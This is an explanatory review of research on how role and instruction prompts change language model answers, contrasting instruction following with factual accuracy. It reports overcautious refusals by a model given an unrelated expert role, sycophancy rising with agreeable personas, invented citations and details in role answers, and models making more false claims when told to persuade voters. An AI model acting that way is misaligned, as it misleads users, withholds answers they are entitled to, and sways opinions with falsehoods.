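# How role and instruction prompts change language model answers on contested questions, and why following instructions is not accuracy

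## How a prompt reaches the model, and what it means to follow it or to be right

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People often ask them questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The answer depends heavily on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The answer to the same question can change, and sometimes reverse, if the company behind an app has told the model to speak as a conservative or if the user has mentioned being a socialist.

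Whether an answer follows the prompt is separate from whether it is true, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. A shift of this kind is therefore not necessarily a malfunction, and an answer that does exactly what the prompt asked may still be wrong.

### From context to answer

The question a user types is often the last and shortest part of what the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. The system prompt is the text that a developer or operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It may set a tone, rule out a topic or assign a point of view, and users may not know it exists. The Spec labels OpenAI's messages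 and developers' messages separately, but in ordinary usage both are system prompts. A role prompt, which many papers call a persona, is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a physicist or a trade unionist. It can appear in the system prompt or in the user's message.

Chat products add more text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names custom instructions and memory among the features that surround the model. Custom instructions are standing requests a user writes once, and memory stores facts from earlier conversations. The full input for "Is immigration too high?" might therefore contain a long system prompt, a note that the user is a nurse in Texas, an earlier exchange about hospital budgets, and then the question itself. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core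 Values* (2026), the new version has a subsection on how memories and other context should inform the way the model interprets what people want.

These layers can conflict. Under the Spec, OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the October revision left that order fundamentally unchanged.

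Software then joins all the messages into one long sequence, with markers that show who wrote what, and cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A sentence about being a trade unionist and the question about immigration both feed into this calculation, so a role can change the answer even when the question stays the same.

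Training determines what the model does with all this text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) explains that pretraining mainly teaches a model to produce plausible continuations. A plausible continuation of a flat-earth pamphlet, for example, would keep arguing that the earth is flat. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. Often they also use human feedback, in which raters judge answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it follows the instructions, or because it is pleasant to read, but a preference recorded on its own does not include the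 reason.

### Contested and settled questions

A settled question, such as what shape the Earth is, has an answer that the evidence establishes, even if some people dispute it. On a contested question, informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, their values differ, or both.

The two sources of disagreement should be treated differently. "Does immigration lower support for welfare?" is a question of fact. It has an answer, but researchers have to choose which countries, years and survey items to compare, and they disagree about the result. "Should immigration be lower?" is ultimately a question of values. Two people could accept every figure in the literature and still disagree, because one cares more about the wages of low-paid citizens and the other about what migrants gain by moving. Political arguments usually mix the two kinds of question, so people can easily mistake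 a preference for a finding.

A grader can mark an answer to a settled question right or wrong. A contested factual question has no agreed answer, but a grader can still check whether the response describes the existing studies correctly and states how much they disagree. For a value question, the grader can check only the factual claims in the response. The 2025 Model Spec makes a similar distinction. Under it, a model should answer "Is the Earth flat?" with the position that has the strongest scientific support, and "Should euthanasia be legal?" by laying out laws, norms and differing perspectives, generally without taking a stance. The exceptions include questions such as whether genocide is justified, where the model should say plainly that genocide is wrong.

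### Two scales for one answer

Instruction following is how well an output does what the prompt asked, whether or not its content is true. The simplest tests use constraints that a program can verify. IFEval, a widely used test that Farajidizaji and Raina describe, checks things like length, required keywords and formatting. Tests of vaguer instructions need a rubric, a short list of what a compliant answer must contain. OpenAI uses 596 short test conversations, each with a rubric, to check compliance with the Model Spec.

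Roles are harder to score because they imply behaviour that nobody has spelled out. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a detailed description of an invented person into the system prompt and then gives the model an everyday errand. For example, the person may be vegan and the errand may be to order dinner, with no mention of veganism in the errand itself. A program then checks the cart for meat. The best model passed 84.7% of the tasks in full, but the score did not measure whether anything the model said was true.

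Accuracy is how well an output's content matches the facts, judged against an answer key or checked evidence. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of correct answers. For longer answers, someone has to decide which claims to count and check them.

Suppose a user writes, "Explain in three sentences, as a flat-earther, what shape the Earth is." The model replies: "The Earth is a flat disc. From any beach the horizon looks perfectly level. If we lived on a spinning ball, we would feel it move."

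This answer earns full marks for following instructions because it has three sentences, speaks as a flat-earther, and states a shape. It fails on accuracy because the shape is wrong, though its second sentence fairly describes what a person on a beach sees. The third sentence is a bad inference, since people don't feel steady motion. The answer would get partial credit from a grader who counted true sentences, but none from a grader who asked only about the shape. Anyone reporting an accuracy score therefore has to say which claim was scored.

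For this prompt, no answer can get full marks on both scales, because the role demands a falsehood. Taking the role out of the prompt opens up the missing combination:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the prompt** | Asked for three sentences with no role, the model describes a slightly flattened sphere in three sentences. | Asked for three sentences as a flat-earther, it describes a flat disc in three sentences. |
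| **Does not follow it** | Asked for three sentences as a flat-earther, it drops the role and describes a slightly flattened sphere. | Asked for three sentences as a flat-earther, it writes a page, in no particular role, about a hollow Earth. |

Farajidizaji and Raina tested this kind of conflict by giving Qwen3.5 models ordinary test questions under two instructions. The first was to answer correctly. The second was to choose a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, give the opposite label when judging whether a text was positive or negative, or give double the correct number in arithmetic. They scored every answer against the original key, so an answer marked correct under the second instruction meant that the model had not followed it.

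A wrong answer under the second instruction is ambiguous, since the model may have obeyed or may simply not have been able to solve the problem. Their main measure gets round this by counting only the questions that a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = (questions right under both instructions) ÷ (questions right under the normal instruction)

On reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), got 70% right when asked normally. When told to choose a wrong option, it still gave the right one on 96% of the questions it had solved. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, got 95% right when asked normally and still gave the right option on only 4% of those questions when told to choose a wrong one. A conventional test would have shown that the small model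 was fairly accurate, but not that it barely responded to the instruction. Larger models did not always follow instructions better. When told to double the answer on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to do so 18% of the time, compared with 5% for a model a third of its size.

In ordinary use, following instructions and being accurate conflict less sharply, but a model can still be better at one than the other. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) measured both in models answering questions from retrieved documents. Models that reason step by step before replying generally followed instructions better, but were not consistently more accurate. GPT-4.1 was weaker at following instructions but still competitive on accuracy, at 0.87. The GPT-5 models did well on both, so a capable model can be good at both. But however capable a model is, if it follows a prompt to answer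 as a flat-earther, its answer about the shape of the Earth will be wrong.

Evidence suggests that a model can give a false answer in a role without coming to represent it as true, much as an actor can say a line without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having models play historical figures, such as Aristotle, who in the role denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. With a system prompt alone, their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, took on the assigned identity every time they checked, but its internal separation of true and false statements changed little. Further training on 300 in-character answers per figure moved the probe's scores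 for the figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way from the model's average for false statements to its average for true ones. The roles did have some effect, as falsehoods that a figure would have believed scored as less false than ones he would have rejected. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

### One answer is not a measurement

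To tell whether a role changed an answer, a researcher compares it with the baseline, which is the answer the model gives with no role or special instruction. The baseline is also a product of training, and in a commercial chatbot there is already a system prompt in place, so researchers can't assume the baseline is the model's real opinion.

A single run does not establish even the baseline, because most chatbots choose tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model nearly always chooses the highest-scoring token, and higher values make the other tokens more likely. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "agree" to some statement and a 40% chance of answering "disagree". A single run will show "disagree" 40% of the time, and even ten runs will fail to produce a majority for "agree" more than a third of the time. In *Auditing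 Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) therefore put each of 70 political statements to each model ten times in every condition, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared twelve ideological roles with a baseline. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists how many answers earlier studies drew, including one 2025 study of political leanings that drew only one.

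Small changes in wording also matter. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each instruction in three ways. When they asked a mid-sized model for the opposite of a financial sentence's true sentiment, its average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings, so the best and worst phrasings must have differed by more than 80 points. Depending on the phrasing, a test that used only one would have found that the model nearly always follows the instruction or that it mostly does not.

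The answer format can also change a model's answer. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed answers and may not explain or qualify it. Much of the research on political leanings uses the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements with fixed degrees of agreement, because free writing would take too much computing at a large scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, collected millions of responses. But a model that would have answered "it depends" must then pick a side, and its score shows a leaning. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' answers flipped under the forced format and changed again when the wording changed slightly or the models could answer freely.

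Researchers disagree on how forced-choice questions change a model's answers compared with open-ended ones. Among the studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews, one found that forced choices become closer to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, another found stronger cultural leanings when the model could answer freely, and a third found the two formats fairly consistent. Because the direction of the effect is uncertain, a forced-choice score is weak evidence of what the same model would write in a conversation.

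### Role-play and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want when nobody has asked for that answer. If a user writes "I've always thought the Earth was flat, what shape is it?" and the model says it is flat, the reply is sycophantic. The model could give the same reply, word for word, to "answer as a flat-earther", but then it would be following an instruction. We can only tell the two cases apart by looking at the prompt.

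Researchers do not always distinguish sycophancy from steerability, which is how far and in which directions prompts can move a model from its baseline. Bućan and colleagues link large swings in a model's political answers to sycophancy. They also cite an experiment in which six commercial models played the leaders of German parliamentary groups and moved towards those leaders' parties. Batzner and colleagues, who ran the experiment, argued that it showed steerability rather than sycophancy. Their term is better, because a model that speaks for a party when told to is not guessing what anyone wants.

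OpenAI's rules make the same division. Under its 2025 Spec, the model should go along with requested role-play without imposing an objective point of view, but the facts in its answers should not vary with how the user phrases the question. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's stated reason is that an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance visible.

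Giving a model a role can also make it more sycophantic. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah and Mishra (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas, and in nine of the models the more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic. A developer who asks only for a warm and friendly assistant may get one that also agrees with its users' mistakes.

The other problem is that an instruction is visible only to whoever wrote it. In one of the OpenAI Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved reply begins with "No". The Spec acknowledges that the user may not know the developer changed the default. To that user, the reply looks like a baseline answer, and if the user had already complained about affirmative action, it would look just like sycophancy.

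## Expert roles on questions with known answers

Advice on prompting often recommends opening with an expert role, such as "You are a world-class physicist", on the theory that this makes the model answer more like a physicist. *Give Claude a role*, an older help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, advised users to describe the role in detail so that the model could embody it better. Exam questions are a good way to test this advice because an answer key shows whether a role made the answers more accurate or only made them sound more expert.

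### Six models and twelve prompts

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested six models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The first set, GPQA Diamond, has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access get about 34%. The second set was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question.

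The researchers compared twelve prompts. One gave the model no role, and eight told it that it was a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three gave it a role with little knowledge: a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All twelve used the same system prompt, which described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline included some praise. To even out random variation, the researchers asked each question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

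On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat a prompt with no role on any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no statistically significant gain (one unlikely to be due to chance) from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. Matching the role to the subject did not help either. For each question, the researchers compared an expert in the same field, an expert in a neighbouring field (a mathematician for a physics question) and an expert in an unrelated field (an economist for a physics question). None did significantly better than no role on GPQA Diamond.

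There were two exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, five expert roles each modestly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. The engineering role, for example, raised it by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, and the researchers suspect the effect is peculiar to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second exception was on GPQA Diamond, where telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child raised its score by 9.8 points. A result like that would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons, and the study made dozens, so it may be luck. The gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash are harder to attribute to chance, but they share one baseline, so they are not five independent confirmations.

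Roles with little knowledge lowered accuracy more consistently. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. A model playing a toddler may answer wrongly to stay in character, even when it knows the right answer. An expert role can't give a model a fact it lacks, so it could only help by getting the model to use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. It's therefore not surprising that roles lower accuracy more easily than they raise it.

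Mismatched roles also led to refusals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials, usually on the ground that it lacked the relevant expertise. This is defensible as role-play, since a real economist might well decline a question about organic chemistry, but the user got no answer even though the model still had whatever chemistry it had learned in training.

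### Why a role can seem to work

Basil and colleagues found that a role could sharply raise accuracy on one question and sharply lower it on another, a difference these averages hide. Someone who adds a role and sees a wrong answer turn into a right one may have observed a real effect, but it won't necessarily carry over to other questions.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, had already found this problem in an earlier generation of models. They tested 162 roles, covering six kinds of personal relationship and eight fields of expertise, on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Overall, adding a role did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but their methods for predicting that role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

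Picking the best role in hindsight can produce such a gain even when roles have no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, whatever its role. If someone tries five roles, the chance that at least one yields the right answer is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to make the same mistakes in different roles.

The same problem affects the most favourable recent result. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined roles such as "mathematician" with a request to think step by step. They tested 20 models, none newer than GPT-4.1, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. Their method beat the better of two role-free prompts in about two-thirds of cases. For the open models, however, they tried two roles in three positions and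 reported only the best of the six combinations. If the six role prompts and two role-free prompts were all equally good, a role prompt would still come first by chance 6/8 = 75% of the time, so a success rate of two-thirds is no evidence that the roles helped.

The 44-point gain looks like a scoring problem. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, rose from 23% to 67% on algebra questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. But with no role, the same model solved 86% of a set of school mathematics problems, so it's hard to believe that it was guessing at algebra. The scoring program looked for the first text that could count as an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a prompt could change the model's score just by changing the wording of its replies. On a commonsense test, the same model fell from 85% to 51% with a role.

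Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for expert roles in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of role, expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of the tasks when each question came with a fairly specialised expert role. With very specialised expert roles, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

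Across all nine models, the specialised roles produced a small but significant average gain, while broad ones such as "expert in math" did not. Each step towards a narrower specialty added about 0.8 points. But another model had written the specialised roles after reading each question. One was an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds numbers up to a whole number. A role that specific also reveals which mathematics the problem involves, so some of the gain may come from the hint. The broad roles are closer to what most users type.

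Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the usual effect because it uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, but accuracy also fell significantly on average in a separate analysis. If "Your favorite color is green" can change a mathematics score, then a difference between "expert" and no role may have nothing to do with expertise.

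### Does role text get in the way of recall?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles made models less accurate. They used MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a role description of about 150 tokens. The long version of the mathematician role even included an instruction to double-check every operation and ended with "Accuracy is your highest value."

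The same roles improved some replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which a second model rated each reply from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They also helped with writing and role-play. Hu and colleagues attribute these gains to better structure and a more fitting tone. Scores fell by 0.65 points for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, the model was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. The correct answer is 35/36, because only a double one totals less. The model got this right without a role, but when given the role of a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

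Hu and colleagues suggest that role text shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts from pretraining. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Longer roles lowered MMLU scores more, and the models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most. Roles matched to the subject cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 68.4% to 46.3%, but they cut the score of Mistral 7B, which has no default system prompt, only from 59.8% to 58.4%.

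The hypothesis also does not easily explain Llama's drop in social science accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% that guessing would give. Trouble recalling facts should not push accuracy below that level. The researchers also had no social science expert among their roles, so for these subjects they used a description of a "genuinely helpful assistant". It seems more likely that the extra text disrupted how this small model chose among the letters A to D. The scoring method compared the probabilities of those letters directly, without letting the model write out an answer first.

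The study also provides little evidence about larger models. All the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, except one that combines several smaller networks. The headline baseline of 71.6% nearly matches the 71.7% reported for Qwen2.5-7B, and no other model in the main results reached 70%, so the headline drop probably describes that model alone. In two models that had learned to reason step by step from a larger model's output, every role raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever the role's subject. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the added text and not from the expertise in it.

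### A test on a 2026 model

The models in these accuracy tests are now old, and a newer one might make better use of an expert role. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. The roles came from a public collection of 503 profiles. Each profile is a kind of manual for one scientific or engineering profession, covering its usual methods, tools and common mistakes. The median profile is about 2,500 words long.

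Kassis tested the model on 4,488 science questions under five system prompts. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." The others were a full profile for the matching profession, only the opening sentence of that profile, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a full profile from an unrelated field. The full matching profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline on average, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, and showed no clear gain on any of the nine tests in the set. It did no better than its opening sentence alone or the profile from an unrelated field. Each answer also cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as at baseline.

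This result counts against a strong version of the recall hypothesis, at least for this model. If role text crowded out recall, adding about 5,000 tokens of it should have clearly lowered the score, but the full profile scored only half a point below the one-sentence role.

Kassis also gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools, three times with the baseline prompt and three times with the full profile of a bioinformatician. The model solved 56.7% of them with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with the profile. Much of the gap came from limits on time and tokens. The model received the profile again at every step, which used up more of the limit, and 88 of 180 attempts with the profile ran out of time or tokens, compared with 61 with the baseline prompt. Among first-round attempts that finished, the success rate was about 88% with either prompt. This comparison is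 imperfect because the prompt affects which attempts finish, but it shows no sign that the profile made the model reason worse.

In one of the nine tests, failed calls made the profile look much more helpful than it was. On the first pass, technical errors at the provider caused 27.9% of the baseline calls to fail, but only 1.2% of those with the profile. A company that did not retry failed calls would have received correct answers to 54.0% of the questions with the baseline and 71.6% with the profile, and might have concluded that expertise added almost 18 points. But the general guide and the wrong profession did just as well. Long prompts failed less often, for reasons Kassis could not identify. Once all the calls had gone through, the profile's advantage was 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance.

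Kassis works for the company that made the profiles. The company would presumably have preferred a gain, so the lack of one is more believable. But the result comes from a single model, on a low reasoning setting, answering questions with one correct answer.

### What a role does change

People who recommend roles can object that exam questions are a poor test of them, because a role specifies the kind of task and reader, and an exam question already makes both clear. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that nobody needs a lawyer's view of what the capital of the United Kingdom is, but he still calls roles "immensely useful" for shaping a response. Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* similarly says that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that even one sentence makes a difference, which is a more modest claim than saying that roles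 make answers more accurate.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of what roles do in ordinary requests, in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They searched logs of real conversations for substantial requests in which the user had assigned a role. They then gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions of each request that differed only in the role. They added the same strict instructions to both versions, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences, so that a program could check compliance. Another model rated the content against a checklist. Three people repeated part of the rating, and they agreed with the model's ratings about as well as they agreed with one another's.

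| Model | Followed strict instructions, no role | With role | Expert depth (1–5), no role | With role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Results for three smaller Qwen models were much like those for the largest one. Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, but not in Claude or Llama. Part of the increase came from longer answers, but in the Qwen models, where the researchers checked, a gain remained among answers of similar length. One user asked for a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The reply without a role described a generic prediction method. When the words "as a data scientist"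 were added, the reply also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

Compliance with strict instructions fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th month salary" in German text and ruled out commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern and passed. When given the role of an analyst, it added a professional explanation and told the user that the pattern contained no commas. The explanation contained four commas, so the response failed.

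Hu and colleagues found that roles improve format and tone, while Ji and colleagues found that they weaken compliance with instructions. Both can be true because Hu and colleagues had a model rate the quality of the replies, and an organised, professional reply scores well even if it breaks a rule about commas. Ji and colleagues found that rules governing the whole text, such as forbidden words or a required length, suffered more than rules about titles and section labels. So a role seems to act as one more instruction, competing with the others. This fits poorly with the idea that role text switches on a single instruction-following mode.

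The role versions also contained somewhat more specifics that nothing in the conversation supported, such as statistics, names of institutions and citations. Asked for a medical case study, a model in the role of a medical researcher supplied a journal reference and the signature of a hospital department head. This effect is weaker than the loss of compliance. It was small in most models, slightly reversed in GPT-5.4, and disappeared in the Qwen models once the researchers adjusted for the greater length of the answers. The researchers did not look up the unsupported details, so some may be true. The raters disagreed about whether the role made the content more correct. On 200 pairs of answers from one model, Qwen and Gemini rated the role answers slightly more correct, while GPT and Claude rated them slightly less correct.

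The extra depth suits some questions better than others. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles, and had another model score the answers out of five. When software picked a suitable expert for each question, the score for expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, answers with the role scored slightly higher overall (4.40 against 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, answers to the plain prompt scored higher (4.44 against 4.32). These differences are small and come from one older model, but they are consistent with a role mainly changing the manner of an answer.

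An expert role is a short way to ask for more specialist detail and professional caution, which helps when the user wants these and has not asked for them in another way. But it is vague. "You are a cardiologist" doesn't specify the audience, and a cardiologist talks differently to a colleague than to a patient, which may be why clarity suffers. A user could instead write "explain this to someone with no medical training". Basil and colleagues recommend working on specific instructions of this kind, but neither they nor the other researchers tested them against roles. These benefits also don't show that roles improve accuracy. A patient who asks about chest pain can recognize that an answer sounds like a cardiologist's, but can't easily tell whether it is more accurate. In Xiao and colleagues' test, answers with expert roles were, on average, no more accurate than answers without them.

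## What happens to accuracy when a model is told to persuade

Expert roles mostly leave accuracy unchanged, but an instruction to persuade can lower it. In the largest experiment on the subject, a prompt that asked for many facts made models more persuasive and less accurate. The models that added the most claims in response also lost the most accuracy.

### Eight ways to argue about British politics

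In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The 707 issues covered topics such as immigration, housing and taxation, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The researchers told the model which position to argue for.

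Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

Each model also received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, point out that other people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt, which told it to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and the moral appeals and the listening approach did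 worse than the basic one.

To check the facts, GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of the same model with web search rated each one from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard 81% of all claims were accurate, but the share was lower when the most persuasive models received the fact-heavy prompt:

| Model | Accurate claims, fact-heavy prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
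|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5's scores differ by 12 to 16 points between the two experiments, so the absolute levels are not very dependable. The drop in accuracy when the model is told to persuade is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

Two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 198 sampled messages, and their ratings agreed well with the software's (a correlation of 0.84). But all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which lost less accuracy under the fact-heavy prompt than the models in the table. A search-based checker might also give a low score to a true but obscure figure because it can't find a page confirming the figure. If so, the real drop in accuracy was smaller than the measured one.

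### Why more facts meant more false ones

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

The experiment does not establish why accuracy fell, but the way models generate text suggests an explanation. Suppose a model has to argue that Britain should raise its minimum wage. It can easily supply the first few supporting facts, because the current rate and the best-known studies appear many times in the training text. By the twentieth fact, it has used those up, and it cannot use facts that count against the increase. It has to turn to thinly documented topics, such as the effect on staff turnover in one industry. Once the model has written "one study found that turnover fell by", the most likely next token is a number, and the model will produce one whether or not it learned the right figure.

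The prompt asked for many high-quality facts. A model writing from memory can produce more facts much more easily than it can tell which are sound, so it did better at supplying many facts than at making sure they were accurate.

Longer answers contain more claims of every kind, including false ones, but length explains only part of the increase in false claims because the share of accurate claims also fell. In round numbers, GPT-4o made 10 claims in the shorter conversation and 25 in the longer one. An accuracy of 78% would mean about 2 false claims in the shorter conversation and 5.5 in the longer one. At the measured 62%, the longer one contained about 9.5. Length therefore accounts for a little under half of the increase, and a higher error rate for the rest. If the first 10 claims were as accurate as before, only about half of the extra 15 were true.

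We would expect this if the model was running out of well-documented facts, or if the prompt led it to replace vague claims with precise ones, which are easier to get wrong. The published figures don't separate these two possibilities.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 points higher than under the ordinary fact-heavy prompt, and it was no more persuasive. The small increase makes this a weak test. But across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than truth.

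Training had similar effects. When a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. By contrast, training the same models on about 9,000 successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the methods that increased persuasion also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". In the 500 conversations that a statistical model had picked as likely to be the most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

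### Arguing for opposing candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy depends on which side it argues for. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, they randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran this experiment for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

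*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and that pro-Trump models moved Harris voters towards Trump. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the effect could be different in a real campaign.

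Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-wing candidates, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

It is easy to read too much into this difference. A model learns a candidate's case from what people have written about it, so if one candidate's supporters posted more false claims online, a model arguing for that candidate could repeat them even when a sound case was available. The fact-checking method could also be stricter with one side. Even a perfectly measured gap would apply only to the claims these models made in these elections, and would not show which candidate had the better policies.

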